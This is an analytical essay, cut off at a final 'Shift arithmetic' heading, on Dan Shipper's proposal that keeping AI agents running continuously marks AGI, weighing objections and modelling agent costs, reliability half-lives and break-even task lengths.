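# Continuous Deployment of AI Agents as an Indicator of Economic Viability and General Capability

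## The proposal and what it claims

Continuous deployment of an AI agent means keeping it running day and night instead of starting it for one task and stopping it afterwards. In July 2025, Dan Shipper, co-founder and chief executive of the newsletter and AI software company Every, proposed this practice as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's loosely defined goal of a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Under his test, AGI arrives when it makes economic sense to keep an agent running continuously.

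The proposal claims that round-the-clock operation shows agents to be both worth their cost and generally capable, meaning competent across many kinds of task, including new ones, without anyone rebuilding them for each. The first claim can be true without the second, since many machines run profitably day and night without any intelligence.

### Agents, tokens and inference cost

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. In *What Is an AI Agent*, a discussion at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a speaker cites the AI company Anthropic's shorter definition of an agent as a language model running in a loop with tool use. In each turn of the loop, the model reads its goal and a record of what has happened so far, then writes out the next action. Ordinary software carries out that action, such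 as opening a web page or running a test, and adds the result to the record. Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold.

Providers measure and bill all this reading and writing in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, usually calculated at the provider's price per token. If a provider charges $5 per million tokens and an agent uses 200,000 tokens an hour, an hour of work costs $1 and a week without a pause costs $168. An agent waiting for a message uses no tokens and costs next to nothing. Shipper reports in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that one of the company's automations uses $62 worth of tokens to make a single slide deck.

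Researchers also measure models by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time.

### Shipper's definition and the reasons for it

Shipper published the definition in Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* on 7 July 2025, and Every updated the page on 13 January 2026. Shipper thinks AI is developing as infants do, who learn to tolerate longer and longer separations from their caregivers until they can function alone. Early code-completion tools worked for as long as it took a programmer to press the tab key, and ChatGPT worked for the length of a full reply. By mid-2025, agents such as Claude Code and Codex worked for between five and twenty minutes. Shipper expected these working periods to lengthen to days and beyond, until starting an agent afresh each time takes more money and attention than leaving it on.

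Part of the proposal's appeal is that anyone can check whether people have decided never to turn their agents off, without first settling what general intelligence is. Shipper contrasts this with the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a human judge takes it for a person. GPT-4 would have passed with Shipper as judge ten years earlier, but a judge in 2025 could ask for a whole website and know at once that no human was answering. The test gets harder to pass as judges learn. Shipper finds the same fault in OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People keep inventing new valuable work that they do together with AI, and each new role adds to what the AI must master. Shipper instead proposes a threshold that is "binary, irreversible, and immovable", arguing that once people run their agents day and night there is no going back, because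 nobody can uninvent the technology.

These advantages are real but smaller than they look. An observer can see that a company leaves its agents on, but must judge separately whether this makes economic sense. The company may be running them at a loss out of enthusiasm, or on a flat subscription that hides the cost, while a more cautious competitor turns down a profitable agent on legal advice. The threshold is binary for one owner and one agent, but the definition doesn't specify how many owners must cross it, and some will cross years before others. Irreversibility is the weakest of the three advantages, because economic sense depends on prices, which can rise or fall. Bitcoin miners, for example, switch their machines off when the coins stop covering the electricity, even though the technology is still available.

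### The five abilities

What turns a remark about running costs into a definition of intelligence is a list. In the Every essay Shipper argues that nobody could meet the threshold without first developing five abilities that are hard to define separately:

1. Continuous learning: the agent learns from experience without a user prompting it to.
2. Memory management: it stores, retrieves and forgets information efficiently over long periods.
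3. Generating, exploring and achieving goals: it defines useful new goals and holds to them for days, weeks or months while circumstances change.
4. Proactive communication: it gets in touch when it has news or needs input, and the user can interrupt and redirect it.
5. Trust and reliability: it is safe enough that users expect no harm or costly errors while they are away.

Shipper deliberately sets no technical criteria for any of them. The definition implies only that all five are present to some extent, and Shipper granted that ChatGPT already had rudimentary memory and proactive communication in 2025. The list therefore works as an inference from behaviour rather than as a checklist. People would not leave an agent on unless it had these abilities, so an agent they do leave on has them.

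Continuous deployment is fairly good evidence that an agent is reliable. *The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly*, an essay comparing definitions of AGI, cites a calculation by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas. If a job takes ten steps in sequence and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the job only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. An agent that works unattended for a week takes far more than ten steps. If its owner leaves it on and still comes out ahead, that suggests either that the agent rarely makes mistakes or that mistakes in that particular job cost little to catch and undo.

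Engineers can build much of an agent's memory and proactive communication into the scaffold. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes five components: an inbox that queues incoming events, timers, a memory store, permissions, and an outbox that delivers results to the user. A timer can make an agent send an unrequested update without any initiative on the agent's part. The memory store carries information from one run to the next without changing the model, and permissions limit the damage a bad decision can do. None of the five components enables an agent to choose worthwhile new goals, and saved notes are only a limited form of learning from experience. A defender of Shipper can fairly answer that the whole system is what counts, including the scaffold. Anthropic also attributes the recent return of always-on agents partly to falling prices and partly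 to better models, which it says grasp users' intentions more reliably and judge better when to check in.

Shipper has since made the goal-setting requirement both narrower and more demanding. In *After Automation*, AGI can choose and revise how it frames a problem, but only in pursuit of a goal or reward that a human has given it. Within that limit, it should be able to "hill-climb any problem" with enough budget and time, improving step by step at anything with a measure of success. This is the strongest form of the capability claim, and it goes far beyond what a token bill could show.

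### Four senses of "running continuously"

The phrase covers at least four different arrangements, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An always-available agent answers at any hour and may also start work when a timer fires or an email arrives. OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September 2026, are a current example. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes the company's promise that a dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" and describes how it reads a user's connected apps between conversations, looking for ways to help. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. This is a fair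 instance of Shipper's proactive communication, and it does not require the dot to run all night. Anthropic says that "always-on" describes the user's experience of such agents in general, and that the agent itself is asleep most of the time, using no tokens, and wakes for short runs.

An agent can also be always computing, which means constantly reading and generating tokens. Shipper intends this sense, although the 2025 essay was somewhat ambiguous. *After Automation*, published on 21 May 2026, says the world is "nowhere near this yet" because even systems like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users can reach at all times, do not produce tokens at all times. In an interview the next day, *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount* (2026), Shipper defined running "all the time" as "actively generating tokens, actively doing tasks for you", without the user ever turning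 the agent off or having to prompt it again, though the user may still guide it.

A third arrangement is one unbroken task, where an agent pursues a single goal for hours or days. Shipper's progression from tab-key completions to twenty-minute runs shows such tasks getting longer. It leads less directly to the always-computing agent than the essay suggests, because an agent might spend three days on one piece of software and then shut down for good, or run for a year on forty-second jobs.

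Finally, a user can run many agents in parallel. *2026: This is AGI*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, predicts that people will go from using AI a few times a day to using it all day, every day, with several instances at once. In this case, we can infer little about any single agent from the total running time. A company that runs 1,008 ten-minute jobs back to back has an agent running for all 168 hours of the week, but no agent has to remember anything or pursue a goal for more than ten minutes.

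A single number separates availability from computing. The duty cycle of a deployed agent is the share of the hours in a week during which it is computing and not waiting:

duty cycle = hours spent computing ÷ 168

Dash, an email agent released to all users of a product called Pepper on 1 December 2026, shows how far the two can diverge. Hutchison (2026) writes in *How Dash Makes Email Proactive, Real-Time, and Reliable* that it began as a job that ran twice a day and now handles mail in five-minute batches. If, for illustration, each of the old runs took ten minutes, fourteen runs a week used 2.3 hours of computing, a duty cycle of 1.4%. If each new batch takes twenty seconds, the 2,016 batches in a week use 11.2 hours, or 6.7%. Users now experience the agent as constant rather than occasional, but under these assumptions it is still idle for more than 90% of the week. Hutchison also reports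 cutting Dash's cost per person to about a quarter of the starting figure during the same work.

### The refrigerator objection

The first objection to the proposal came from Stefan Wirth, a reader who commented under the Every essay. Wirth liked the economic framing but pointed out that servers and fridges are always on too, and that this does not make them intelligent. To fix this, Wirth suggested requiring that an agent be smart enough to recognise its own limits and ask a human for help, much as a generalist knows when to call in a specialist.

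The best reply is in Shipper's own essay, which requires agents to keep thinking, learning and acting by themselves between interactions, whereas a refrigerator only holds a temperature. The 2026 interview adds the requirement of a stream of tokens and completed tasks, which also rules out a server that sits idle until someone requests a page. Wirth's proposed fix is already largely in the original essay, since proactive communication includes asking for input.

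The reply answers the refrigerator example but not the underlying objection. A bitcoin-mining computer runs without pause, and its owner keeps it on for the reason Shipper gives, that the output is worth more than it costs to run. The word "agent" excludes that computer, but not a language model that reads a company's incoming invoices around the clock, files each one correctly, and can do nothing else without a new scaffold. Such a system acts between requests, generates tokens all day if enough invoices arrive, and may well pay for itself. Shipper could correctly answer that it neither learns nor sets goals, but then it is disqualified because it lacks those abilities, and its continuous operation plays no part in the judgment.

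### What continuous operation can establish

An agent does not need to run continuously to be economically viable. If a slide deck is worth $500 to a company and costs $62 in tokens and an hour of checking, the agent has paid for itself, and the company can turn it off until the next deck. Most useful tools are also used only when needed. Continuous operation is a stricter test because it also requires enough valuable work to occupy the agent on nights and weekends.

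Read literally, the criterion is sufficient, because "it makes economic sense" is already part of the definition. The observable version, that people keep agents running, is only suggestive. It becomes stronger evidence when the owner pays full price for the tokens, counts the hours staff spend checking, and renews after seeing the results. Its strength also depends on what "continuous" means. An agent that is active 2% of the time can stay on all year because keeping it on costs almost nothing, so its owner has hardly had to decide anything.

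The capability claim is weaker if it means that continuous deployment is necessary for general capability. A generally capable system could be so expensive that people run it only for problems worth thousands of dollars an hour, or a regulator could forbid anyone to leave it unattended. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper makes a similar argument, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's history of the term. It holds that AGI requires neither autonomy nor real-world impact, which implies that a highly capable system could be general even if nobody deployed it.

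Continuous operation is also not sufficient for general capability, as the invoice agent shows. It is suggestive evidence, and its strength depends on the work. Years of profitable operation on a steady stream of similar documents are almost no evidence of breadth. If the same agent stayed profitable while its owner kept giving it unfamiliar problems, and nobody rebuilt the scaffold in between, the inference to general capability would be much stronger, though mostly because of the variety of the work rather than the hours of operation. Price also complicates the inference, because a provider that halves its token price can make an uneconomic agent economic overnight without changing what it can do.

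### Other economic definitions

Others had defined machine intelligence by its usefulness before Shipper. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's mission statement refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its agreement with Microsoft reportedly went further, tying AGI to systems capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Sun, who cites all three, thinks such definitions have long been drifting towards the measurable and the achievable. The mission statement's definition is more demanding than Shipper's in one respect, because it specifies breadth directly with the word "most", while Shipper relies on the five abilities to ensure it. It is also harder to apply, because the answer depends on whether one counts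 jobs before or after the economy has adjusted. Farm machinery took over what had once been most people's work, but nobody concludes that tractors outperform humans at most work today.

Sequoia's definition is looser than either. In their essay for the firm, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang call AGI "the ability to figure things out", and say that they write as investors and have no standing to offer a technical definition. Their example is an agent that receives a vague request to find a recruit, works through hundreds of profiles and several dead ends, and after 31 minutes returns one name and a draft email. In January 2026 they declared that AGI had arrived by this standard, with coding agents as the first case, though they conceded that agents still lose context and sometimes take the wrong approach. Sequoia has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it invests in companies and Grady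 and Huang urge founders to build on these agents.

*The AGI Question Nobody Is Asking Correctly* reconciles the two positions by saying that Sequoia asks whether an agent can do the work and Shipper asks whether people can leave it running. This seems right, and it also shows how much Shipper's test depends on trust. The host of The AI Daily Brief's *Code AGI is Functional AGI (And It's Here)* (2026), a podcast episode that compares the two essays, thinks they disagree mainly about which point on a shared trajectory should be called AGI.

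One could also define AGI by its economic role alone, without claiming that it has general intelligence. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, written in October 2025, compares AGI to the word processor. No scientist would single out "processing words" as one natural ability, yet everyone knows what a word processor is and how thoroughly it changed secretarial work. AGI in this sense would be a machine that covers enough intellectual tasks that people use it instead of hiring someone. This economic claim can hold whether or not a general ability underlies those tasks.

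The AI researcher Julian Togelius rejects all economic definitions of AGI. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, Togelius (2024) argues that once a machine outperforms people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people move on to work nobody could have imagined in advance, as the descendants of farmers became management consultants and rheumatologists. On this view, no technology could be better than humans at whatever they will invent in response to it. Togelius was writing about OpenAI's wording, and Shipper makes nearly the same complaint about it, so the "immovable" threshold seems at first to avoid the objection.

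Shipper's test only partly escapes dependence on circumstances. Togelius also observes that a language model sent to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would have little economic use because it could not milk the cows or bring in the harvest. The same model could therefore qualify as AGI by Shipper's test in one century and fail in another. Its status could also change within a few years. Shipper's later *After Automation* argues that as cheap machine competence spreads to everyone, its output becomes uniform and loses value. An agent that earns its running costs while few competitors have one may stop doing so once they all do.

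## Theory: when keeping an agent running pays

Leaving an agent on all week amounts to deciding 168 times to run it for another hour. This makes economic sense only if even the least valuable hour is worth more than it costs, which is a much stronger condition than the agent being worth its cost on average.

Suppose an agent costs $3 an hour to run. During 40 office hours a week, it does work worth $50 an hour. In the other 128 hours, it tidies files and rechecks old reports, which is worth $1 an hour. If the owner leaves it on all week, it produces $2,128 of value for $504, a gain of $1,624. If the owner turns it off outside office hours, the gain is $1,880. Leaving it on all week therefore wastes $256, even though the agent produces an average of $12.67 an hour, well above its $3 cost.

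An owner with a backlog gives the agent the most valuable job first and works down the list, so the least valuable hour is spent on the last job the agent reaches that week, whatever the time of day. Whether it pays to keep the agent running all week depends on the value of that hour. The backlog also has to be long enough to fill the week. An agent that does an hour of human work in ten minutes gets through 1,008 human hours of work in a week, about as much as 25 full-time employees.

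Factories run expensive machines through the night to spread the purchase price over more hours. A customer who rents a model by the token has no purchase price to spread, and can run four copies from nine to five on weekdays for about the same bill as one copy around the clock. Running an agent overnight makes more sense for someone who owns the hardware, because the extra hours cost only electricity. It makes even more sense for a subscriber on a flat fee, who pays nothing for extra hours up to the plan's limit.

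Shipper's point about the cost of starting an agent afresh leads to one exception to the hour-by-hour rule. Let S be the cost of a restart and L the loss per idle hour, meaning the running cost minus whatever the agent's work in that hour is worth. Leaving the agent on through a gap of g hours pays when

g × L < S

If an employee who costs $100 an hour needs six minutes to brief the agent again, S is $10. At the example's loss of $2 an hour, the owner should leave the agent on through any gap shorter than five hours, such as a lunch break, but turn it off overnight.

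### Why a sleeping agent often wins

Restarting an agent costs almost nothing when the scaffold saves its notes and wakes it when something happens, the arrangement Anthropic recommends to developers. Whether it pays to keep the agent running constantly then depends on how much it spends checking for events when nothing has happened.

An agent can be expensive to run because the model rereads its record at every turn. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agent costs, reports that this repeated context dominates many agents' bills. In one analysis it cites, text that the system had already processed and stored accounted for about 59.5% of the estimated cost.

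Suppose a mail agent reads a 50,000-token record each time it runs, at $5 per million tokens, so each run costs 25 cents. Running it once a minute, or 10,080 times a week, costs $2,520. Running it only when a message arrives costs $35 for 140 messages a week. Providers often charge less for stored text, but even if that discount cut the cost of running every minute to a tenth, it would still be $252, about seven times the undiscounted cost of running once per message.

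A record that never resets raises the cost further, because the agent rereads all of it every turn. If every turn adds 500 tokens, an agent that takes 1,000 turns without a break reads about 250 million tokens in total, or $1,250 worth before any discount. Saving a short summary and starting a fresh record every 100 turns cuts that cost by roughly nine tenths, because the agent then reads only about 25 million tokens, plus the summaries.

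An agent that watches constantly can notice things for which nobody set a trigger, which is sometimes worth paying for. But an agent that wakes every hour catches most of them too, with 168 checks a week that cost $42 in total. Constant watching is worth the extra money only if delays of up to an hour cost the owner more than the difference, which is $2,478 a week at full price or $210 with the discount. Better engineering of an always-available agent therefore reduces the tokens it generates while waiting, which takes it further from the uninterrupted stream of tokens that Shipper has in mind.

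### The half-life model

Real agents sometimes fail, unlike the agent considered so far, and they fail more often on longer tasks. The research organisation METR measured how success rates fall with task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for this pattern in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

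Ord supposes that a task is a chain of steps, that failure at any step ends the attempt, and that the risk is the same in every minute of human-equivalent work. Success then decays with task length as a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the agent's time horizon T is its half-life:

probability of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Both t and T are measured by how long the work would take a human, so they don't depend on how fast the agent works.

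High reliability requires much shorter tasks. With a 27-hour horizon, the model predicts 80% success on tasks of 8.7 hours, 90% on tasks of about four hours, and 99% on tasks of 23 minutes.

### The break-even length

The half-life is enough to work out when an agent is cheaper than a person. Let c be the inference cost and r the cost of human review, both per hour of human-equivalent work. One attempt at a task of length t costs (c + r) × t. If the owner retries until an attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success, or 2^(t/T). The cost per accepted result includes the failures and the time people spend reviewing them:

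cost per accepted result = (c + r) × t × 2^(t/T)

A person does the same task for w × t, where w is the fully loaded labour cost per hour: wages plus benefits, payroll taxes and overhead. The t cancels, and the agent is cheaper when

t < T × log₂(w ÷ (c + r))

Suppose, for illustration, that T = 27 hours, close to that of the best public models of late 2026, with c = $3 and w = $100. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) assumes a range of $100 to $200 for skilled knowledge workers, and $100 is the bottom of that range. Without review, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 137 hours. If review costs $20 per hour of work, the limit falls to about 57 hours.

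| Change to the inputs | Limit without review (hours) | Limit with $20 review (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 57 |
| Halve the inference cost c | 164 | 60 |
| Make inference free | none | 63 |
| Halve the review cost r | 137 | 79 |
| Double the horizon T | 273 | 114 |
| Halve the labour cost w | 110 | 30 |

Each halving of the inference cost adds 27 hours to the limit without review. With review, the first halving adds less than three hours and even free inference adds fewer than six, whereas halving the cost of review adds 22. Each halving or doubling of the wage bill, w, moves both limits by 27 hours, so an employer can adjust them for a different wage bill.

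The 137-hour figure assumes that picking out the good results is free. At this limit, the probability of success is exactly (c + r) ÷ w, which is 3% here, so the agent makes about 33 attempts at a task of more than three working weeks for each good result. An automatic test can sometimes pick out that result for free if the task is a piece of software, but nobody can do so for a market analysis.

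The formula also applies to the least valuable hour. For work on which nobody would spend $100 an hour, it should use the value of the result instead of w, and that value may be far lower. Suppose the agent's night jobs are worth $10 per hour of human-equivalent work. If checking is free, jobs of up to about 47 hours are worth running, but if each review costs $20, no job is worth running, however short, because the review alone costs more than the result.

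### What happens when failures repeat

The derivation assumes that retries are independent, that each failed attempt runs to full length, and that review catches every failure. None of these assumptions holds exactly, and the independence assumption causes the largest error.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and call it "certainly wrong" to treat outcomes as independent given the task's length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites their finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. If outcomes were independent, about 60% would be expected. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, perhaps because it lacks a skill the task needs or misreads the instructions in the same way each time.

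If an agent always succeeds on half of all 27-hour tasks and never on the other half, its overall success rate is 50%, so the half-life model predicts two attempts per success. But an owner who keeps retrying a task from the second half will keep paying for attempts that never succeed.

The break-even length stays the same even if the owner can't rely on independent retries. Suppose the owner tries the agent once and gives every failure to a person. The expected cost per hour of task length is then (c + r) plus w times the probability of failure. This total is below w whenever the probability of success exceeds (c + r) ÷ w, which is the same threshold as before, but the savings are smaller. On a 27-hour task with a $20 review, the cost per hour of task length is $46 with independent retries and $73 with a single attempt that a person takes over if it fails.

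After a failure, the owner must decide separately whether the agent should try again. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and the owner can't tell them apart beforehand. After one failure the task is probably a hard one, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 50% to 18%. If a review costs $20, a retry is worthwhile only when its chance of success is at least 23%, so the task should go to a person. If checking is free, the threshold is 3% and the agent should try again.

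Assuming that every attempt runs to full length is pessimistic. If a reviewer, or a test that runs alongside the agent, stops each attempt at its first fatal mistake, failures cost less and the limits rise from 137 and 57 hours to about 200 and 96. But if an agent keeps repeating steps without making progress, a failed attempt may cost more than a successful one. Liu and Li report that token use varies substantially between runs of the same task, with occasional expensive detours.

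Imperfect review matters most for tasks near the break-even length. At 57 hours the agent fails 77% of the time, so if a reviewer misses one failure in ten, about a quarter of the accepted results would be bad. With the same reviewer, about one accepted result in 400 would be bad on one-hour tasks. An owner who counts the damage from bad results should therefore keep tasks well below the break-even length, and shorter still if the reviewer is a similar model that may make the same mistakes.

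### Whether long runs become safer

Once a run is under way, the owner can leave it going or restart it from a saved point. Under the half-life model, the choice makes no difference because the risk of failure per minute is constant. If the risk falls as the run proceeds, an agent that has survived its first day is worth more than a fresh one, so the owner has a reason to leave it running. If the risk rises, the owner should restart it often.

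METR's original data already fit a constant risk poorly. The length of task that models completed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length they completed half the time. The half-life model predicts a factor of about three. In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

probability of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

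When k is 1, this is Ord's model. The risk falls over the course of the task if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. METR's factor of four to six corresponds to a k of roughly 0.63 to 0.82, which agrees well with Hamilton's estimates for models. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, because every model's k was significantly below 1.

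The break-even formula becomes

t < T × (log₂(w ÷ (c + r)))^(1/k)

With k = 0.7, the limits in the worked example rise from 137 to 274 hours without review and from 57 to 79 hours with it. But the predicted failure rate on one-hour tasks also rises, from 2.5% to 6.7%. An agent that does 168 such tasks a week would fail about 11 times instead of four, and the length of task it completes 99% of the time drops from 23 minutes to under four. These figures probably matter more than the 274 hours to an owner who wants to sleep while the agent works. They are also the least certain. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and yields a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

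A k below 1 also does not show that long runs become safer. Some tasks may simply be easier per minute than others, as Ord's 2025 paper notes in a footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of five hours and half have one of 100 hours. Success is 73% on five-hour tasks and 35% on 50-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the 73% would predict about 4% at 50 hours. The risk appears to fall over time because the hard tasks have mostly failed by 50 hours and the easy ones remain, but within each task it is constant.

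Zhao proves that this is a general problem. No curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task if the curve is of METR's type or the Weibull type. Controlled tests suggest that the mixture explanation is at least plausible. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success across 10,664 runs fell geometrically with task length, as in the half-life model, and the rate of decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the AI model. Success fell fastest on tasks where one wrong edit spoiled every later step. So an agent's T depends on the kind of task, and its owner needs to use the T for the job in question in the formula.

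Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs gives some support to a rising risk for several leading models. That analysis depends on a further assumption, that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. The drop was larger for gpt-oss-20b at longer lengths. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b.

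When Zhao gave the first model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate fell back to its level on a short task. These are small models on an artificial problem, and the result may not carry over to agents that write software or handle mail, but it favours stopping at a point where someone can check the work. If someone checks a task once at its midpoint and each half is retried as needed, the break-even length doubles under the half-life formula, from 57 hours to 114 in the example with review, not counting the cost of the handover.

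### Stakenborg's feasibility model

Margot Stakenborg combined Ord's half-life with prices and wages in *Agent Economics*, posted on 6 February 2026. In the base case, the agent has a five-hour half-life and takes 80 steps, at $0.22 each, for every hour the work would take a person. The person costs $150 an hour. The agent's cost per step rises somewhat on longer tasks because the record grows.

| Task length | Chance of success | Agent cost per success | Human cost |
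|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 57.4% | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | $243,000 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | $124 million | $12,000 |

Stakenborg concludes that agents make economic sense for tasks shorter than a day but quickly become absurd for longer ones, and that cheaper inference does little to change this. The reasoning is sound, because reliability affects the bill more than price does. On an eight-hour task, raising an agent's half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) from one hour to five cuts the expected number of attempts from 256 to about three, a factor of 84. A 25-fold cut in the price per step reduces the bill by a factor of 25 at most.

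The forecast became outdated much faster than the reasoning. With a 27-hour half-life and every other input unchanged, the 80-hour task takes about eight attempts instead of 65,536, and its cost falls from $124 million to under $15,000. That is still more than the person charges, but an owner in a hurry might pay it. According to the post, a half-life of 40 hours or more requires either brute-force scaling or a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to learn on the job.

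Stakenborg seems too pessimistic about splitting tasks, even on the post's own inputs. Stakenborg estimates that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. But in the post's table, the agent's cost for a four-hour task is about a third of the human cost. Six of those, plus the post's $15 for each handover, come to about 0.35 times the human cost. The remaining difference would have to come from context lost between the pieces or from work that doesn't divide cleanly. Stakenborg mentions both but quantifies neither.

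A day later, after Ord pointed to Hamilton's results, Stakenborg revised the model. An accompanying calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, lets users switch between the two curves. With k = 0.7 and the original five-hour half-life, a 40-hour task costs about $13,700 in inference per success and an 80-hour task about $176,000. Both costs are still far above the human cost, but the agent breaks even on tasks of about 24 hours instead of 16.

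The revision also raises review's share of the cost. In the first post, oversight accounts for about $90 of the eight-hour task's $597 cost. The revised model includes a review cost for every attempt, based on a fifth of the time a person would need for the whole task. Inference then costs $17.60 per hour of human-equivalent work and review costs $30, or 63% of the total. Stakenborg therefore claims that human review, not computing, is the main cost of complex tasks.

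The 63% follows directly from the assumed review time, which no measurement supports. If reviewers need a tenth of the original time, their share falls to 46%. The claim that review makes up more of the remaining cost as inference gets cheaper is more robust than the number. In the worked example with c = $3 and r = $20, review is already 87% of the cost. The claim fails where software can do the checking, which Stakenborg gives as a reason why coding agents succeeded commercially before others.

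Catalini, Hui and Wu make the same argument about the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). They expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of verifying it, until verification limits growth. Similarly, when c reaches zero in the break-even formula, the limit is T × log₂(w ÷ r), and only a longer horizon, cheaper review or a more expensive alternative can raise it.

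### How the threshold moves with price

Every version of the condition includes prices, so a change in price alone can determine whether an agent is worth running. Consider a weak agent with a two-hour horizon that costs $0.50 per hour of human-equivalent work and sorts records that software can check automatically. Each job would take a person half an hour, and the work is worth only $5 an hour. The agent succeeds on 84% of jobs, so each hour of attempted work produces $4.20 of value on average. Its owner should keep it running as long as there are records to sort. If the agent's price rose to $5 an hour, it would cost more than it produces, and the owner should turn it off.

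A far more capable agent, with a 200-hour horizon, might cost $150 per hour of human-equivalent work. It would be more expensive than a person who costs $100 per hour, however short the task. If the provider halved its price, the same agent would be cheaper than the person on tasks of up to 83 hours, provided that checking is free.

The threshold also depends on local wages. Suppose local staff can review the work in a fifth of the time it would take them to do it. With a 27-hour horizon and $3 inference, the limit is 57 hours where labour costs $100 an hour and 27 hours where it costs $10. Once several agents can do a job, each must be compared with its cheapest rival, so an agent that is clearly better value than human labour can still fail the test because a competitor charges less.

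## Theory: which work suits an agent that never stops

Whether an agent's least valuable hour is worth its price depends on why work remains in that hour. An extra hour can be valuable because events need a response whenever they occur (coverage), because work has piled up (a backlog), or because more attempts may find a better answer (open-ended search). Other work is mostly held up by people, laboratories or markets, so an extra hour of the agent's time adds very little.

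### Why another hour has value

Coverage includes support lines, security monitoring and on-call repair. The value of an hour of coverage is the chance that something happens in that hour multiplied by what a prompt response saves. If a server fails once every 1,000 hours on average, and fixing it immediately instead of the next morning saves $5,000, an hour of coverage at night is worth $5. The agent mostly sits idle during that hour, since an ordinary alarm can start it. It computes for longer only when detecting the problem takes judgment. For example, a security agent that checks login records for intruders computes as long as records keep arriving.

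A backlog, such as a code migration or a store of unprocessed documents, can keep an agent computing until the work runs out. At two minutes each, 100,000 documents take one copy of an agent 3,333 hours, or about 20 weeks of continuous running. The owner could run 20 copies and finish in a week. After that, only new documents remain. If 2,000 arrive each week, they occupy one copy for 67 hours, a duty cycle of 40%. Review capacity may also limit how many hours the agent can usefully run. A full-time reviewer who spends a minute on each document clears 2,400 a week, and the agent can process that many in 80 hours. Running it for the other 88 hours of the week would only add to the unchecked documents.

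Open-ended search, such as making a program faster or running research experiments, comes closest to the always-computing agent that Shipper has in mind, because there is always something else to try. But the value of each new attempt falls. If attempts are independent and equally promising, the hundredth has a 1% chance of being the best so far. An agent that makes an attempt every ten minutes can then expect about 7.5 new bests in its first week, counting the first attempt, and only 0.7 in its second. An agent that learns from its attempts should do better, and a late improvement can still be worth a lot. Cutting 0.1% from a $50 million computing bill saves $50,000. Search also needs quick evaluation. Software can time a piece of code in seconds, but a laboratory experiment might leave the agent idle for three days.

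When an agent's work depends on replies from others, the speed of those replies limits how fast the work gets done. For example, a purchase might take ten exchanges with a supplier, each with three minutes of work for the agent and a four-hour wait. The purchase would take 40.5 hours, and the agent would work for only half an hour, or 1.2% of the time. A faster agent would barely shorten it. To keep one agent busy all week, the owner would need about 81 such purchases under way at once, and they could all be nearly identical.

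Much office work is of this kind, and an assistant also has to notice that somebody is waiting. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) tested this in a simulated company where nobody assigned the agent tasks. It had to find 120 pending tasks in employees' mail, chats, calendars and files, and then carry them out. Across 17 models, scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, missed 60 of the 120 tasks in a typical run. The strongest models lost most of their points while carrying out the tasks, most often when operating business systems. In each test, the agent searched a snapshot of one employee's workspace once, so the scores don't show how much an assistant would gain by running continuously. Repeated searches might catch some of the missed tasks, but those tasks were already in the workspace when the agent searched it, so running when they arrived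 would not have been enough.

### Shift arithmetic

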